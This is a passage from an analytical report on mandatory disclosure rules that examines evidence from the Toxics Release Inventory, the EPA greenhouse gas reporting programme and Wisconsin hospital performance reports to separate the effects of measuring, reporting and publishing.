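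In the model in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017), stricter enforcement makes firms hide less but also investigate less. A firm that plans to hide bad results expects a fine, so investigating is worth less to it. Even an honest firm has less reason to investigate, because the public becomes more confident in untested products when inspectors find nothing hidden. Some leniency can therefore be the best policy, even where extra inspections would cost nothing.

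A company must run trials to get a new drug approved, so a duty to post results is unlikely to stop those. The risk is that the company will skip studies it isn't required to do. Dranove and Jin give the example of a company that limits its research into side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found. These are predictions from theory, though, and none of this work estimates how much testing real firms give up.

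### Making firms find out

American chemical law is a rough example of a duty to report without a general duty to measure. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Wagner described it in 1997, a manufacturer had to notify the EPA of a new chemical and hand over the results of any safety tests it had done, but it did not have to do any. Only about 17% of the notices contained any information on long-term safety. A firm that reported a worrying result could expect a demand for more tests or a long proceeding over restrictions, while a firm with nothing to report would probably hear nothing more from the EPA. The EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed to it. By 1983 it had done so for only 4% of new chemicals.

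The 17% shows that a duty to report test results can exist for years while firms produce few results to report. It does not show that the duty reduced testing, because nobody knows how many of these chemicals firms would have tested if they could have kept the results to themselves.

The TRI required plants to report their releases of each listed chemical, even if they didn't already have a figure. After 1988, a plant covered by the law could not say it had never looked into those releases without admitting that it had broken the law. The duty also protected managers who wanted to know what their plants released. An engineer who proposed measuring emissions in 1980 was creating evidence against the company, but by 1988 the engineer could explain that the company needed the figures for a federal form.

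A duty to report known hazards and a duty to measure can have opposite effects on how much a firm learns. A reporting duty alone gives the firm a reason not to look for hazards, since it must disclose any it finds. A duty to measure takes away the option of not looking. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, wants courts to help where regulation falls short, through liability rules that make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. Legislators writing rules for AI developers also have to choose whether to require disclosure only of what a company already knows or to require it to investigate.

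A firm with a duty to measure can still choose how carefully to do it, as the TRI's handbook estimates showed. More specific rules leave gaps too. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

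A firm that designs its own test has an incentive to pick an easy one. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (*Test Design*, 2019) concluded that sellers who choose what information to provide will tend to use simple pass-or-fail tests, and that a public authority could do better by raising the standard for a pass. The problem may be worse for AI models, where a test done with little effort can miss an ability that the model has. But to set a demanding test, a regulator has to know roughly where the danger is, and for a new hazard the firm may be the only one that can know.

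## Whether the Toxics Release Inventory reduced pollution, and who put pressure on firms

Releases reported to the TRI fell steeply, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall was real and how much of the real reduction the TRI caused. The TRI let each plant decide how carefully to estimate its releases, so the reported figures could fall even if pollution did not.

### How far the reported figures fell

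Totals for different years are comparable only if they cover the same chemicals and industries. With the same list in both years, EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory* shows a 45% fall, from 3.40 billion pounds in 1988 to 1.86 billion in 1998. EPA's *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990) gives a higher 1988 total of 4.57 billion pounds, even though the later report also counts waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal. The later report leaves out chemicals whose reporting rules had since changed, such as ammonia and hydrochloric acid. Comparing the 4.57 billion with the 1998 total would give a fall of 59%.

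| Releases (millions of pounds, rounded) | 1988 | 1995 | 1998 | Change, 1988–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To air | 2,183 | 1,201 | 921 | −58% |
| To water, land and wells on site | 786 | 486 | 506 | −36% |
| Sent elsewhere for disposal | 428 | 289 | 429 | None |
| Total | 3,396 | 1,977 | 1,856 | −45% |

On these figures, releases fell by 42% from 1988 to 1995. Fung and O'Rourke give 45% for the same years, probably because they used an earlier edition. Plants revise their old reports and the EPA adjusts its list of comparable chemicals, so a year's total can change between editions.

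More than four-fifths of the decline up to 1998 was in air emissions. Waste sent elsewhere for disposal fell by a third and then returned to its original level. Much of that rebound happened between 1996 and 1997, when the metal waste that plants sent away for solidification rose from 59 million to 145 million pounds. The EPA had just begun to collect more detail on metals, so plants may have already been sending some of this waste away but reporting it under another category.

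The decline continued after 1998. Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data* reports a 59% fall from 1988 to 2006 for the original chemicals and industries. The EPA's latest national analysis, which covers 2023, uses 1998 as its long-term baseline instead. According to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025), releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, and by 21% between 2014 and 2023. The earlier 45% fall and this 54% fall cannot be combined into a 75% fall since 1988, because mines and power stations did not report before 1998 and now account for a large share of releases. About two-thirds of the 3.3 billion pounds that the EPA counted for 2023 was land disposal, largely by metal mines.

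These industries also explain much of the recent trend. According to EPA's *Trends in Releases* (2024), reduced land disposal by metal mines contributed most to the fall in releases between 2013 and 2022. Air releases fell by 245 million pounds after 2014, and power stations accounted for 138 million of that. American power companies were burning much less coal by then, for reasons that had little to do with the TRI. The early years are therefore better evidence about what disclosure did, although their data are the least reliable.

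### How much of the fall was real

Reported releases were 9% lower in the second round of reports than in the first. The EPA attributed over 66% of the reduction at the ten plants with the largest decreases to better estimates and a better understanding of the rules. Most comparisons start from 1988 for this reason. But plants kept changing their methods after 1988. An engineer who replaced a crude estimation factor from a handbook with a better one in 1991 could halve a plant's reported releases without changing its actual releases.

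A few plants can also distort a national trend. In 1995 seven food-processing plants reported that they had recycled 4.00 billion pounds of hexane, a solvent, on site. The next year they reported zero for both years, but they never corrected their 1995 forms. The total waste that manufacturers handled fell by 11.5% between 1995 and 1998 if this hexane is counted, but the EPA calculates that the total rose by 3.8% if it is excluded.

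The hexane case was probably a mistake, but Natan and Miller (1998) found in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* that some plants had lowered their reported waste by reclassifying recycling as part of the production process, which they did not have to report. Both cases concern the total waste that plants handled, most of which they recycled or treated, so we can't infer much from either about the smaller amount that they released.

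*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, doesn't distinguish between releases and waste generated. It concludes that the apparent reductions in TRI releases were largely "paper changes", partly because, it argues, plants passed their releases on to other firms without generating less waste. Some plants surely did this. But off-site disposal was no higher in 1998 than in 1988, so it cannot explain the 1.54-billion-pound fall in on-site releases. Plants may have sent more to recyclers and treatment companies, which the release totals exclude. That would be a disappointing way to cut releases, but if the recyclers handled the chemicals properly, less still reached the air.

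Air monitors provide a more independent check. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured at the EPA's monitoring stations, and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the measurements. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses outside the TRI, so a mismatch does not prove that plants misreported. The study also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many real-world figures that made-up numbers tend not to follow. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit the pattern.

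Plants can also drop out of the data. If a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds a year to 9,500, it falls below the reporting threshold and its releases disappear from the inventory, although it may still be letting 9,000 pounds evaporate. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that reporting thresholds could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

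The effect on the national total is probably smaller. On the EPA's constant list, plants filed 2,575 fewer forms for 1998 than for 1988. A plant can process up to 25,000 pounds of a chemical without reporting it. If every missing form hid that much, the total would be:

2,575 × 25,000 = 64 million pounds

This is about 4% of the decline, but the true share could be higher because new reporters may have replaced many that dropped out.

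Even a real cut in pounds released may not reduce the danger. EPA's *2008 Key Findings* reports that releases of carcinogens fell by 6% in pounds between 2007 and 2008, but rose by 10% when each chemical was weighted by how strongly it causes cancer. The rise was mainly due to waste companies burying more asbestos. Most of it went into landfills built for hazardous waste, where few people would breathe it, so the weighted figure does not measure exposure.

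### Evidence from oil refineries

*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005), a study of oil refineries, is the best attempt to find out whether plants actually changed how they operated. A paint maker can lower its reported total by switching from a listed solvent to an unlisted one, which may be just as harmful. Refineries have little room to do this because crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs.

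Bui linked each refinery's TRI reports to confidential census data on its inputs and products. Toxic air releases from refineries fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995, while output rose and shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which are associated with higher releases. Bui also examined three groups of listed chemicals that refineries use as materials. Between 1987 and 1992 the average refinery used more of each group, yet releases fell by 1.7% to 22%. Releases to water rose by more than half, but this increase was less than 3 million pounds, while air releases fell by some 42 million pounds. Refineries therefore cannot simply have moved their pollution from the air to the water.

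Bui concludes that the improvement was real. The study rules out lower output and chemical substitution as explanations, but it cannot entirely rule out changes in how the refineries estimated their releases, because the refineries reported the figures themselves.

Cleaner refineries were also slightly less productive. A typical difference in releases between refineries was associated with a productivity difference of about 1.2%. This counts against the idea that measurement mainly helped firms find savings, since a plant that stopped wasting valuable chemicals should have become more productive. But the difference is small, and some refineries may have found savings while others spent money to clean up.

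### What else was pushing releases down

Nobody knows what would have happened to releases without the TRI. The government did not track them before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and the law applied to manufacturers across the country at once, so there is no unaffected region either. If releases had already been falling by 5% a year and had continued to do so, they would have been 30% lower by 1995, and most of the 42% decline would have had nothing to do with disclosure. If they had been rising with industrial output, the TRI might have reduced releases by more than 42%.

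Air pollution law was becoming stricter at the same time. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA expected the bill to require cuts of 74 to 90% in toxic air emissions nationwide. The rules took years to write, so many came too late to force the cuts that firms made before 1995. But a company planning a new unit in 1991 knew the rules were coming and had good reason to design the unit to comply.

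Older rules for ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide and soot, also reduced toxic releases. The same equipment can often catch both, and the rules already covered a class of vapours that includes some toxic chemicals, such as benzene. Bui compared refineries in counties that had failed to meet national air standards, where the rules are stricter, with refineries elsewhere. Those in the stricter counties released 1.24 pounds less toxic air pollution a year for each barrel of daily capacity, where the average was 5.8 pounds. A county's status depends on its ordinary pollutants, not its toxic ones, so the difference probably reflects the stricter rules rather than a reaction to the TRI. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also had lower toxic air releases.

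The 33/50 programme also overlapped with the TRI. Companies in the programme volunteered to cut their releases of certain listed chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The EPA launched it in 1991, so some of the cuts that count towards its goals predate it. A few of the chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. A cut in releases of those chemicals could therefore be due to any of at least three policies. But the 33/50 programme could not have worked in the same way without the TRI, because companies needed the TRI figures to set a baseline and show progress. Some of its achievements are arguably an indirect effect of disclosure.

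Canada's National Pollutant Release Inventory began with reports for 1993. Harrison and Antweiler (2003), in *Incentives for Pollution Abatement*, found that regulation, or the threat of it, explained more of Canadian plants' reported reductions than public pressure did. This agrees with the refinery results. It also means that the Canadian inventory is not a clean test of disclosure alone, since regulators were active there too.

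### Whether investors reacted

Investors' reactions to the TRI are the easiest to study because public companies have a share price. The EPA published the first national figures on 19 June 1989, and Hamilton (1995) found that companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. These two studies did much to establish the view that the TRI worked through the stock market. According to Bui, Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that investors in chemical companies reacted only after several rounds of reports, when they could compare one year with another.

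Bui found a statistical problem in this kind of study. Researchers usually estimate how much each company's share price would have moved on an ordinary day, subtract that from the actual movement, and average the difference over many companies. The average is informative if each company's unexplained movement is independent of the others, but the TRI figures come out on the same day for every company, and companies in the same industry also respond to the same news.

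The effect of this can be large. Suppose that the shares of 50 oil companies each have unexplained daily movements of about 2%. If the movements are independent, the standard error of their average is:

2% ÷ √50 = 0.28%

An average fall of 0.7% is two and a half times as large as this, and looks like a genuine reaction. Now suppose that the movements have a correlation of just 0.1, because news about oil affects all of the companies a little. The standard error becomes:

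2% × √((1 + 49 × 0.1) ÷ 50) = 0.69%

A fall of 0.7% is now quite unremarkable.

The 2% and the 0.1 are invented, but the 0.7% is what Bui found for oil companies in the TRI on the first announcement day. The simple method made it look significant. Bui then treated the companies as a single portfolio, to account for their tendency to move together, and looked at five days around each announcement. Returns differed significantly from zero on only four of 50 days, two up and two down. Chance alone would produce two or three such days. In 1990, OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised oil prices on the day of the announcement, which shows how easily other news can affect the results.

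The same news is probably more likely to affect many oil companies at once than many firms in the mix of industries studied by Hamilton and by Konar and Cohen, so Bui's result weakens their findings but doesn't overturn them. Even a real one-day fall in share price might not worry managers much. The losses in the early studies were short-lived, as *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* points out, while pollution-control equipment is a large and lasting expense.

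*How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) gives another reason to doubt that shareholders drove the cuts. The study followed thousands of plants as they began to disclose the chemicals added in 1995, when the list nearly doubled. Plants owned by privately owned firms improved more than those owned by publicly traded companies. The opposite result would be more likely if falling share prices had been the main source of pressure. But private owners may find it easier to make long-term investments, so the comparison does not show that investors had no influence.

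Plants near their company's headquarters also improved faster. Doshi and colleagues suggest that senior managers live in the community and hear its complaints, and that they can more easily send expert help to a plant close by. Only the first reason depends on outsiders. The working paper contradicts itself on whether larger or smaller plants improved more. In the version published in 2013, Doshi and colleagues concluded that large plants improved more slowly than small ones in sparse regions and about as fast in dense regions.

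The list expansion is useful because many plants already knew how to fill in the form. But there is still no baseline, because plants had not reported the new chemicals before. The results also show only which plants responded most strongly to the mandate as a whole, so they can't identify which part of it caused the response.

### Whether neighbours and the public reacted

People living near a plant have the most direct interest in its releases. Bui and Mayer (2003) tracked the prices of Massachusetts homes that sold more than once and found no significant effect of reported releases. They used data by postal zone, which can contain thousands of homes, so they could have missed a fall in prices on the few streets beside a factory. According to Doshi and colleagues, Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari (2006) did find that disclosed pollution could lower the value of neighbouring houses.

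Neither result has an obvious implication for the plant. House prices fall when buyers care about pollution, but homeowners bear the loss. Bui observes that cheaper neighbouring property could even benefit the plant. The plant comes under pressure only if the homeowners organise, sue or complain to someone with power over it.

Most people could not use the inventory to put pressure on firms because they did not know it existed. *TRI to Communicate* (Atlas, 2007) surveyed the public and found that few people had heard of it. Campaign groups tried to make up for this. The Environmental Defense Fund, for instance, ran a website called Scorecard that turned the figures into local rankings. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, it later stopped, as did most of the other groups doing similar work. Even in 2022, the EPA's own search page was so complicated that the agency advised visitors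 to watch a video first.

The public may still have influenced firms in some places, even though average awareness was low. The same article cites early evidence that health risks fell most in states that did more to analyse and circulate the data, and later work that found stronger results in places with more environmentally engaged residents. Such places may also have had stricter regulators and greener companies. But if disclosure caused those differences, some people who read the data did influence firms, and one active local group could have had more influence than the thousands of residents who had never heard of the TRI.

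### Governments as readers

In 1990 the EPA said it had recently used the inventory's data to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions from the country's 40 worst plants. Just 50 plants accounted for 36% of all releases and transfers reported for 1988, so officials could visibly reduce the national total by talking to a small number of companies, even if few members of the public read the reports.

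By 2004 about 35 states had added their own right-to-know laws, and some had also set a target of cutting statewide TRI releases by 10 to 70%. Bui compared refineries in states with targets, in states that added other programmes (such as extra reporting, technical help, education and grants) but no target, and in states that relied on the federal TRI alone. Refineries in states with other programmes but no target were no cleaner than those under the federal TRI alone. But after a state adopted a numerical target, its refineries released 10 to 14 pounds a year less per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries, controlling for how much they had released at the start.

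Bui therefore considers pressure from state and local government the most likely way the TRI reduced refinery releases. The comparison gives some support for this, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The average refinery released less than 9 pounds per barrel of daily capacity, so a typical one could not have cut 10 to 14. A few very dirty refineries must have strongly influenced the result. States that adopted targets also started with much dirtier refineries, which released about 53 pounds, compared with 25 to 32 elsewhere. Those refineries had more room to improve, and perhaps more cheap ways to do it, and adjusting for the starting level may not fully remove that advantage.

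The lack of any effect in the states without targets may matter more for the question of measurement. Those states gave plants more information and more help in using it, but this seems to have made no difference at refineries unless someone also set a goal. However, refineries already had their federal figures, so the result concerns only additional information, and a plant that had never measured anything might have gained more.

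*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reaches a similar conclusion about disclosure laws more generally. It compares three ways they might work. Persuasion changes the public's opinions or the firm's values, economic pressure works through companies' market value, and legal pressure comes from regulators and lawsuits. The article finds little evidence for persuasion or economic pressure, and more for legal pressure. Its best example is California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer. The warnings are so common that people often ignore them, but the lists of chemicals behind them led directly to new state and federal rules.

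Legal pressure also has limits, according to the article. Agencies often keep disclosure data in a separate programme where other staff can't easily use it, and the disclosures have led to few lawsuits. The article also concludes that the TRI did not cause firms to reduce pollution, which is hard to reconcile with the state targets. If regulators used TRI data to set goals that plants then met, the TRI did contribute to those cuts, though not on its own.

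Regulators could have done much of this with unpublished figures, because plants report to them directly. These cuts therefore count mainly as an effect of reporting, one of the steps between measurement and outside pressure. Publication may still have mattered, because legislators are more likely to set a target after their voters read about the worst polluters in the newspaper. Bui's study cannot distinguish state governments that acted on their own from those that acted under public pressure.

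### Why weak pressure from readers does not prove a measurement effect

Investors and house buyers seem to have reacted weakly or briefly to the TRI, and most of the public never knew about it. Their responses therefore probably explain only a small part of the TRI's effect on firms. The rest could have come from internal measurement, but also from firms' expectations of how people would respond, from regulators, or from comparison with peers.

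Companies that act because they expect a reaction from the public or investors can prevent the reaction that researchers look for. A speed camera that makes drivers slow down produces few fines, so someone who counted only the fines would think it had no effect. Similarly, a company that cuts its emissions early may attract no protest and suffer no fall in its share price. The average company's experience can also be a poor guide to what managers fear, because a long local campaign against one firm may be enough to alarm fifty others that never face one.

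Regulators account for another part of the decline, and the evidence for their role is stronger than the evidence for any group of private readers. Some firms may also have learned from their competitors' figures. Bui notes that competitors could use TRI reports to infer a firm's costs and efficiency, but none of these studies tests whether they did.

Some direct testimony supports the measurement effect. William Reilly, who ran the EPA in 1990, said that some executives were only then finding out how many valuable chemicals they were wasting, though he had every reason to praise a programme his agency ran. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which is much more sceptical, accepts that information generated inside the firm appears to have been a major motive in the individual success stories. It finds such stories rare, and places all of them in the period just after the law passed. The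 article does not seem to address how this concession complicates its main argument. It counts learning inside the firm as a form of persuasion, yet dismisses persuasion as a cause of environmental improvement.

The timing of the success stories fits a measurement effect, but it also fits fear of bad publicity. Managers can be surprised by their plant's total only once, so a measurement effect would fade after the first cuts. The national figures have a similar pattern. Releases of the chemicals on the EPA's constant list fell by about 7% a year between 1988 and 1995 and by about 2% a year over the next three years. Fear of publicity would produce much the same pattern, because firms normally make their cheapest cuts first, whatever their reason. A company that feared bad publicity in 1989 would also have started with leaking valves and left more expensive changes until later.

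## Studies that separate measuring from publishing

Under the TRI, there are few cases where a firm knows its own figures and outsiders do not, but an American greenhouse gas programme left two years between measuring and publishing. In Wisconsin, some hospitals received a confidential report on their results, while others had theirs published in the newspaper. In both cases, publication seems to have had more effect than private knowledge, although weaknesses in each study limit what we can say about measurement.

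### Two years of unpublished greenhouse gas figures

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of industrial plants to calculate and report their yearly emissions, in most cases if they emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Plants began measuring in January 2010 and had to submit their first reports by 30 September 2011. The EPA published those reports on 11 January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) uses the delay between measurement and publication to estimate the effects of each separately.

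To find the effect of publication, Tomar compared emissions in 2010 and 2011 with emissions in 2012 and 2013. Plants measured and reported in all four years, so in the four-step scheme the difference between the two periods is P + U. Canadian plants served as the control group, because they face similar demand, draw on the same network of oil and gas pipelines and had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. American emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones after publication. (The result would be the same if American emissions had stayed level while Canadian ones rose by 8.6%.)

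Several other explanations fit the data poorly. Tomar controlled for regional gas prices, which matter because American gas became cheap in these years and burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning oil. Plants do not seem to have moved their emissions abroad, since the cuts were concentrated in industries that are hard to relocate, such as cement and glass. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7%, so the plants were not simply producing less, though this estimate loses statistical significance with the full set of controls.

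One of the supporting results is hard to believe. After publication, American companies' capital spending rose by 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian companies. Capital spending averaged 8.1% of assets, so this would mean that companies increased their total capital spending by nearly a third because the EPA published their plants' emissions online. Something else was probably also pushing up American investment, and it could have affected emissions too.

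### What happened while the figures were private

To find the effect of measuring, Tomar compared plants' carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 and 2011 with those in 2008 and 2009. But this comparison gives the combined effect of measuring and reporting to the EPA (M + R), because plants started doing both under the same rule. Most plants also had no carbon dioxide figures for 2008 and 2009, so Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, a toxic gas that the EPA already tracked.

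The method relies on the fact that the same fuel, burned under the same conditions, gives off the two gases in constant proportions. Suppose a boiler released 20 tons of carbon monoxide and 30,000 tons of carbon dioxide in 2014, when the EPA had figures for both. That is 1,500 tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of carbon monoxide. If the boiler released 24 tons of carbon monoxide in 2009, its carbon dioxide that year was probably about:

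24 × 1,500 = 36,000 tons

Tomar's actual model estimated these proportions for many industrial processes at once, starting from earlier engineering estimates. It then produced figures for every year from 2008 to 2013.

Emissions did not fall when plants began to measure. The central estimate is a rise of about 4% relative to Canada, and Tomar gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.1% to a rise of 11%. That interval looks too narrow. The regression reports a coefficient of 0.037 and a standard error of 0.042, on a logarithmic scale, which imply:

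0.037 ± 1.96 × 0.042 = −0.045 to 0.119

This range runs from a 4.4% fall to a rise of about 13%. The published range matches a 90% interval. Under either range, measuring and private reporting are unlikely to have cut emissions by close to the 11.2% estimated in the same regression after publication, but they could have cut them by 3%. All the plants in the programme, including the power stations that Tomar left out, emitted 3.2 billion tons in 2010, and 3% of that is 96 million tons.

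The carbon monoxide method is also fairly rough. When Tomar tested it on plants whose emissions were known, it explained 42% of the variation. It may miss the small improvements that measuring would prompt. An operator who saves fuel by letting less excess air into a boiler reduces its carbon dioxide but may increase its carbon monoxide, and the method would then show emissions going up.

Plants had known since April 2009 that the EPA would publish their figures, so any early response to that prospect should also have shown up in 2010 and 2011. The lack of a fall in those years is more striking as a result. But managers could not see a full year's total until 2011, and may have needed months to approve and install new equipment, so some of the 2012 cuts could be a delayed effect of measurement.

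Tomar gives two reasons why a delayed effect is less likely. First, some repairs are quick. New controls and sensors on a boiler at an arsenal in New York took three days to install and cut its carbon dioxide by 4%. Second, the plants with the highest emissions for their output in 2010 did not cut significantly more than others in 2011, as they might have if they were reacting to their own figures. However, larger projects take more than a year.

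Tomar also checked the result against company totals that large firms had voluntarily sent to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that surveys companies about their emissions. These figures needed no estimation, and they again showed no significant change in 2010. However, these companies had been calculating their emissions since at least 2008, so their head offices learned little from the new rule. The sample was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect.

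### Whether the plants had anything to discover

Most of the carbon dioxide in Tomar's test came from burning fuel, which plants have to buy. Under the simplest method the EPA allows, a plant calculates its emissions by multiplying the fuel it used by a standard factor. Only the largest units need equipment that monitors their emissions continuously, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000. For many plants, then, the new figure was fuel use converted to emissions, which gave a manager who already knew the fuel bill no reason to change anything.

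The rule required plants to report on individual boilers and furnaces, not only a total. A plant with one gas meter and six boilers may know its fuel bill without knowing which boiler wastes the most. Firms also turn down energy savings that would pay for themselves, possibly because they lack information. Plants therefore probably had savings to find, but measuring alone did not lead them to find much.

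The result is therefore good evidence that firms do little when they learn to express a familiar cost as pollution, but much weaker evidence about hazards they have never measured, such as the dioxins from the smelter in Georgia.

An experiment with airline captains suggests that measuring even a familiar cost can change behaviour if it shows who is responsible. Airlines know what they spend on fuel, and captains affect the bill through choices such as whether to shut down an engine while taxiing. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) told all the captains in an eight-month study at Virgin Atlantic that the airline was monitoring their fuel use. Some captains also received feedback, personal targets or the chance to earn a donation to charity. Those who learned only about the monitoring still became more economical, and the researchers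 concluded that monitoring and targets were particularly effective. But because every captain was told about the monitoring, the researchers had no unmonitored group and had to estimate its effect by comparing behaviour before and after.

No outsider saw the captains' figures, so the four-step scheme counts the change in their behavior as a measurement effect. For the captains, it was closer to anticipated response, because their employer was watching them. A firm's measurement effect may often be employees reacting to what their managers might think. The greenhouse gas reports identified boilers and furnaces, not the people who ran them, which may be another reason they had so little effect when they weren't published.

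### Peer comparison and the fear of legislation

Tomar found little sign that readers outside industry reacted to the published figures. Shares in companies with high emissions for their size moved much like those of cleaner competitors around the publication date. Plants in consumer-facing industries did not cut emissions significantly more than others, nor did plants in states where more people believe that humans cause climate change. Investors had also written none of the 766 letters that the EPA received about the programme's proposed rules for burning fuel. Manufacturers wrote the vast majority, and environmental groups wrote seven.

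U was therefore probably small, and most of the 7.9% belongs to P. Tomar finds some evidence for both peer comparison and anticipated response.

The manager of a cement plant usually knows roughly how much a local competitor produces. Once the competitor's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per ton of cement. If many managers did this, the dirtier plants should have moved closer to the cleaner ones. The spread of emissions within American industries did narrow after publication, by 20 to 31% relative to Canada. Plants also cut emissions by 7.4 percentage points more if their owners regularly looked up other companies' financial reports, but the dataset behind this estimate identified the company correctly only about 60% of the time. A smaller, more accurate dataset gave a similar estimate that was not statistically significant.

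Tomar's best test of peer comparison uses the delay in publication. During 2012, a plant could look up its competitors' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Plants that ranked as more carbon-intensive than their local competitors in 2010 made larger cuts in 2012. Their 2011 rank did not help predict the cuts. If dirty plants had been catching up for other reasons, the more recent rank should have predicted the cuts better.

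Another possible reading is that the plants were just completing cuts they had begun before the EPA published anything. Tomar's equation includes both the 2010 and 2011 ranks, so it effectively compares plants that ranked equally in 2011. Among these, plants with a worse rank in 2010 cut more in 2012, but they had already improved relative to their competitors before publication.

The evidence on legislation is suggestive but weaker. Congress had paid for the programme partly to prepare for possible limits on greenhouse gases, so companies could reasonably see reporting as the first step towards regulation. Plants in states whose senators tended to support climate bills cut their emissions by about 5% more than others. Plants whose owners had given money to the local member of the House of Representatives also cut more, perhaps to make a friendly politician look good. The result for senators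 is significant only at the 10% level, and states that elect such senators differ in many other ways. The threat of regulation had also weakened by the end of 2010, as the prospects for a national price on emissions faded, although companies may still have feared a later attempt.

The programme may soon end. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to abolish reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories, as E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* explains. The exception is oil and gas, where Congress required reports in 2022 and then suspended them in 2025. According to EPA (2025), most of that industry would not report again until 2034, and gas distributors would stop permanently.

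The EPA has not finalised the proposal, so the duty to report emissions for 2025 still stands, but the agency has postponed the deadline twice. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from 31 March to 30 October 2026, and in October EPA (2026) announced a further delay to 10 March 2027. Abolishing the programme would remove the duties to measure, report and publish at the same time, so researchers could not easily use the abolition to separate the effects of each duty.

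### Hospitals with public reports, private reports and none

In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care around Madison, Wisconsin, published a report comparing 24 local hospitals. The report rated each hospital's deaths and complications in several kinds of care as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, and listed the best hospitals first. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

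Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the state's other 98 general hospitals for comparison. They randomly chose some to receive a private report on their own performance and sent the rest no report.

Analysts calculated all the scores from state records, so the hospitals did not measure anything themselves. But a hospital that received a private report learned something about itself that outsiders did not know. Comparing these hospitals with those that received no report therefore comes close to isolating M. Comparing hospitals whose reports were public with those whose reports were private gives P + U. R is absent because nobody reported the scores to a regulator.

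The researchers surveyed the hospitals about nine months later, and *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed the hospitals' results for two years. Most of the analysis concerns maternity care, where scores varied most.

| Outcome | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care (of seven) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
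| Improvement activities in cardiac care (of four) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care that still scored worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The contrast is clearest for bleeding after delivery, which hospitals thought was a major cause of low maternity scores. Low scorers that received a private report knew as much about their own performance as those whose results were in the newspaper, but were far less likely to do anything about bleeding. The groups were small, so the percentages look more precise than they are. The 88% figure for the public group represents seven of eight hospitals.

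Managers of the hospitals in the public report were also the most critical of its data, especially if their hospital had scored badly. Their hospitals still did the most to improve, so firms may respond to a published figure even if they think it is wrong.

The survey relied on hospitals' own accounts of what they were doing, and a hospital that has just been listed near the bottom in a newspaper has a strong incentive to say it is working to improve. The two-year follow-up is better evidence because it used state records of patient outcomes. Private reports made no visible difference among hospitals that started with low scores. About a third of them improved whether they had received a private report or no report, probably in part because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

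### Whether the private reports helped after all

A second analysis in the 2005 study reached a different conclusion. It covered changes in maternity scores at all hospitals, not just low scorers, and accounted for hospital size and how much chance could affect each score. In this analysis, hospitals with private reports improved significantly more than hospitals with no report, and about as much as hospitals in the public report.

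The discrepancy came mainly from one large regional hospital, the only one in the public report whose rating got worse. When the researchers left it out, the average improvements were 0.69 with a public report, 0.37 with a private report and 0.10 with none. The steps are then:

Private knowledge: 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27

Publication: 0.69 − 0.37 = 0.32

On these figures, which exclude the large hospital, private knowledge accounts for 46% of the total improvement. Private reports therefore look quite useful even in the version that favours publication. With the large hospital included, publication adds almost nothing. Leaving it out is hard to justify, since a public report that doesn't improve a large hospital has failed to help many patients, but letting one hospital decide the result is also uncomfortable.

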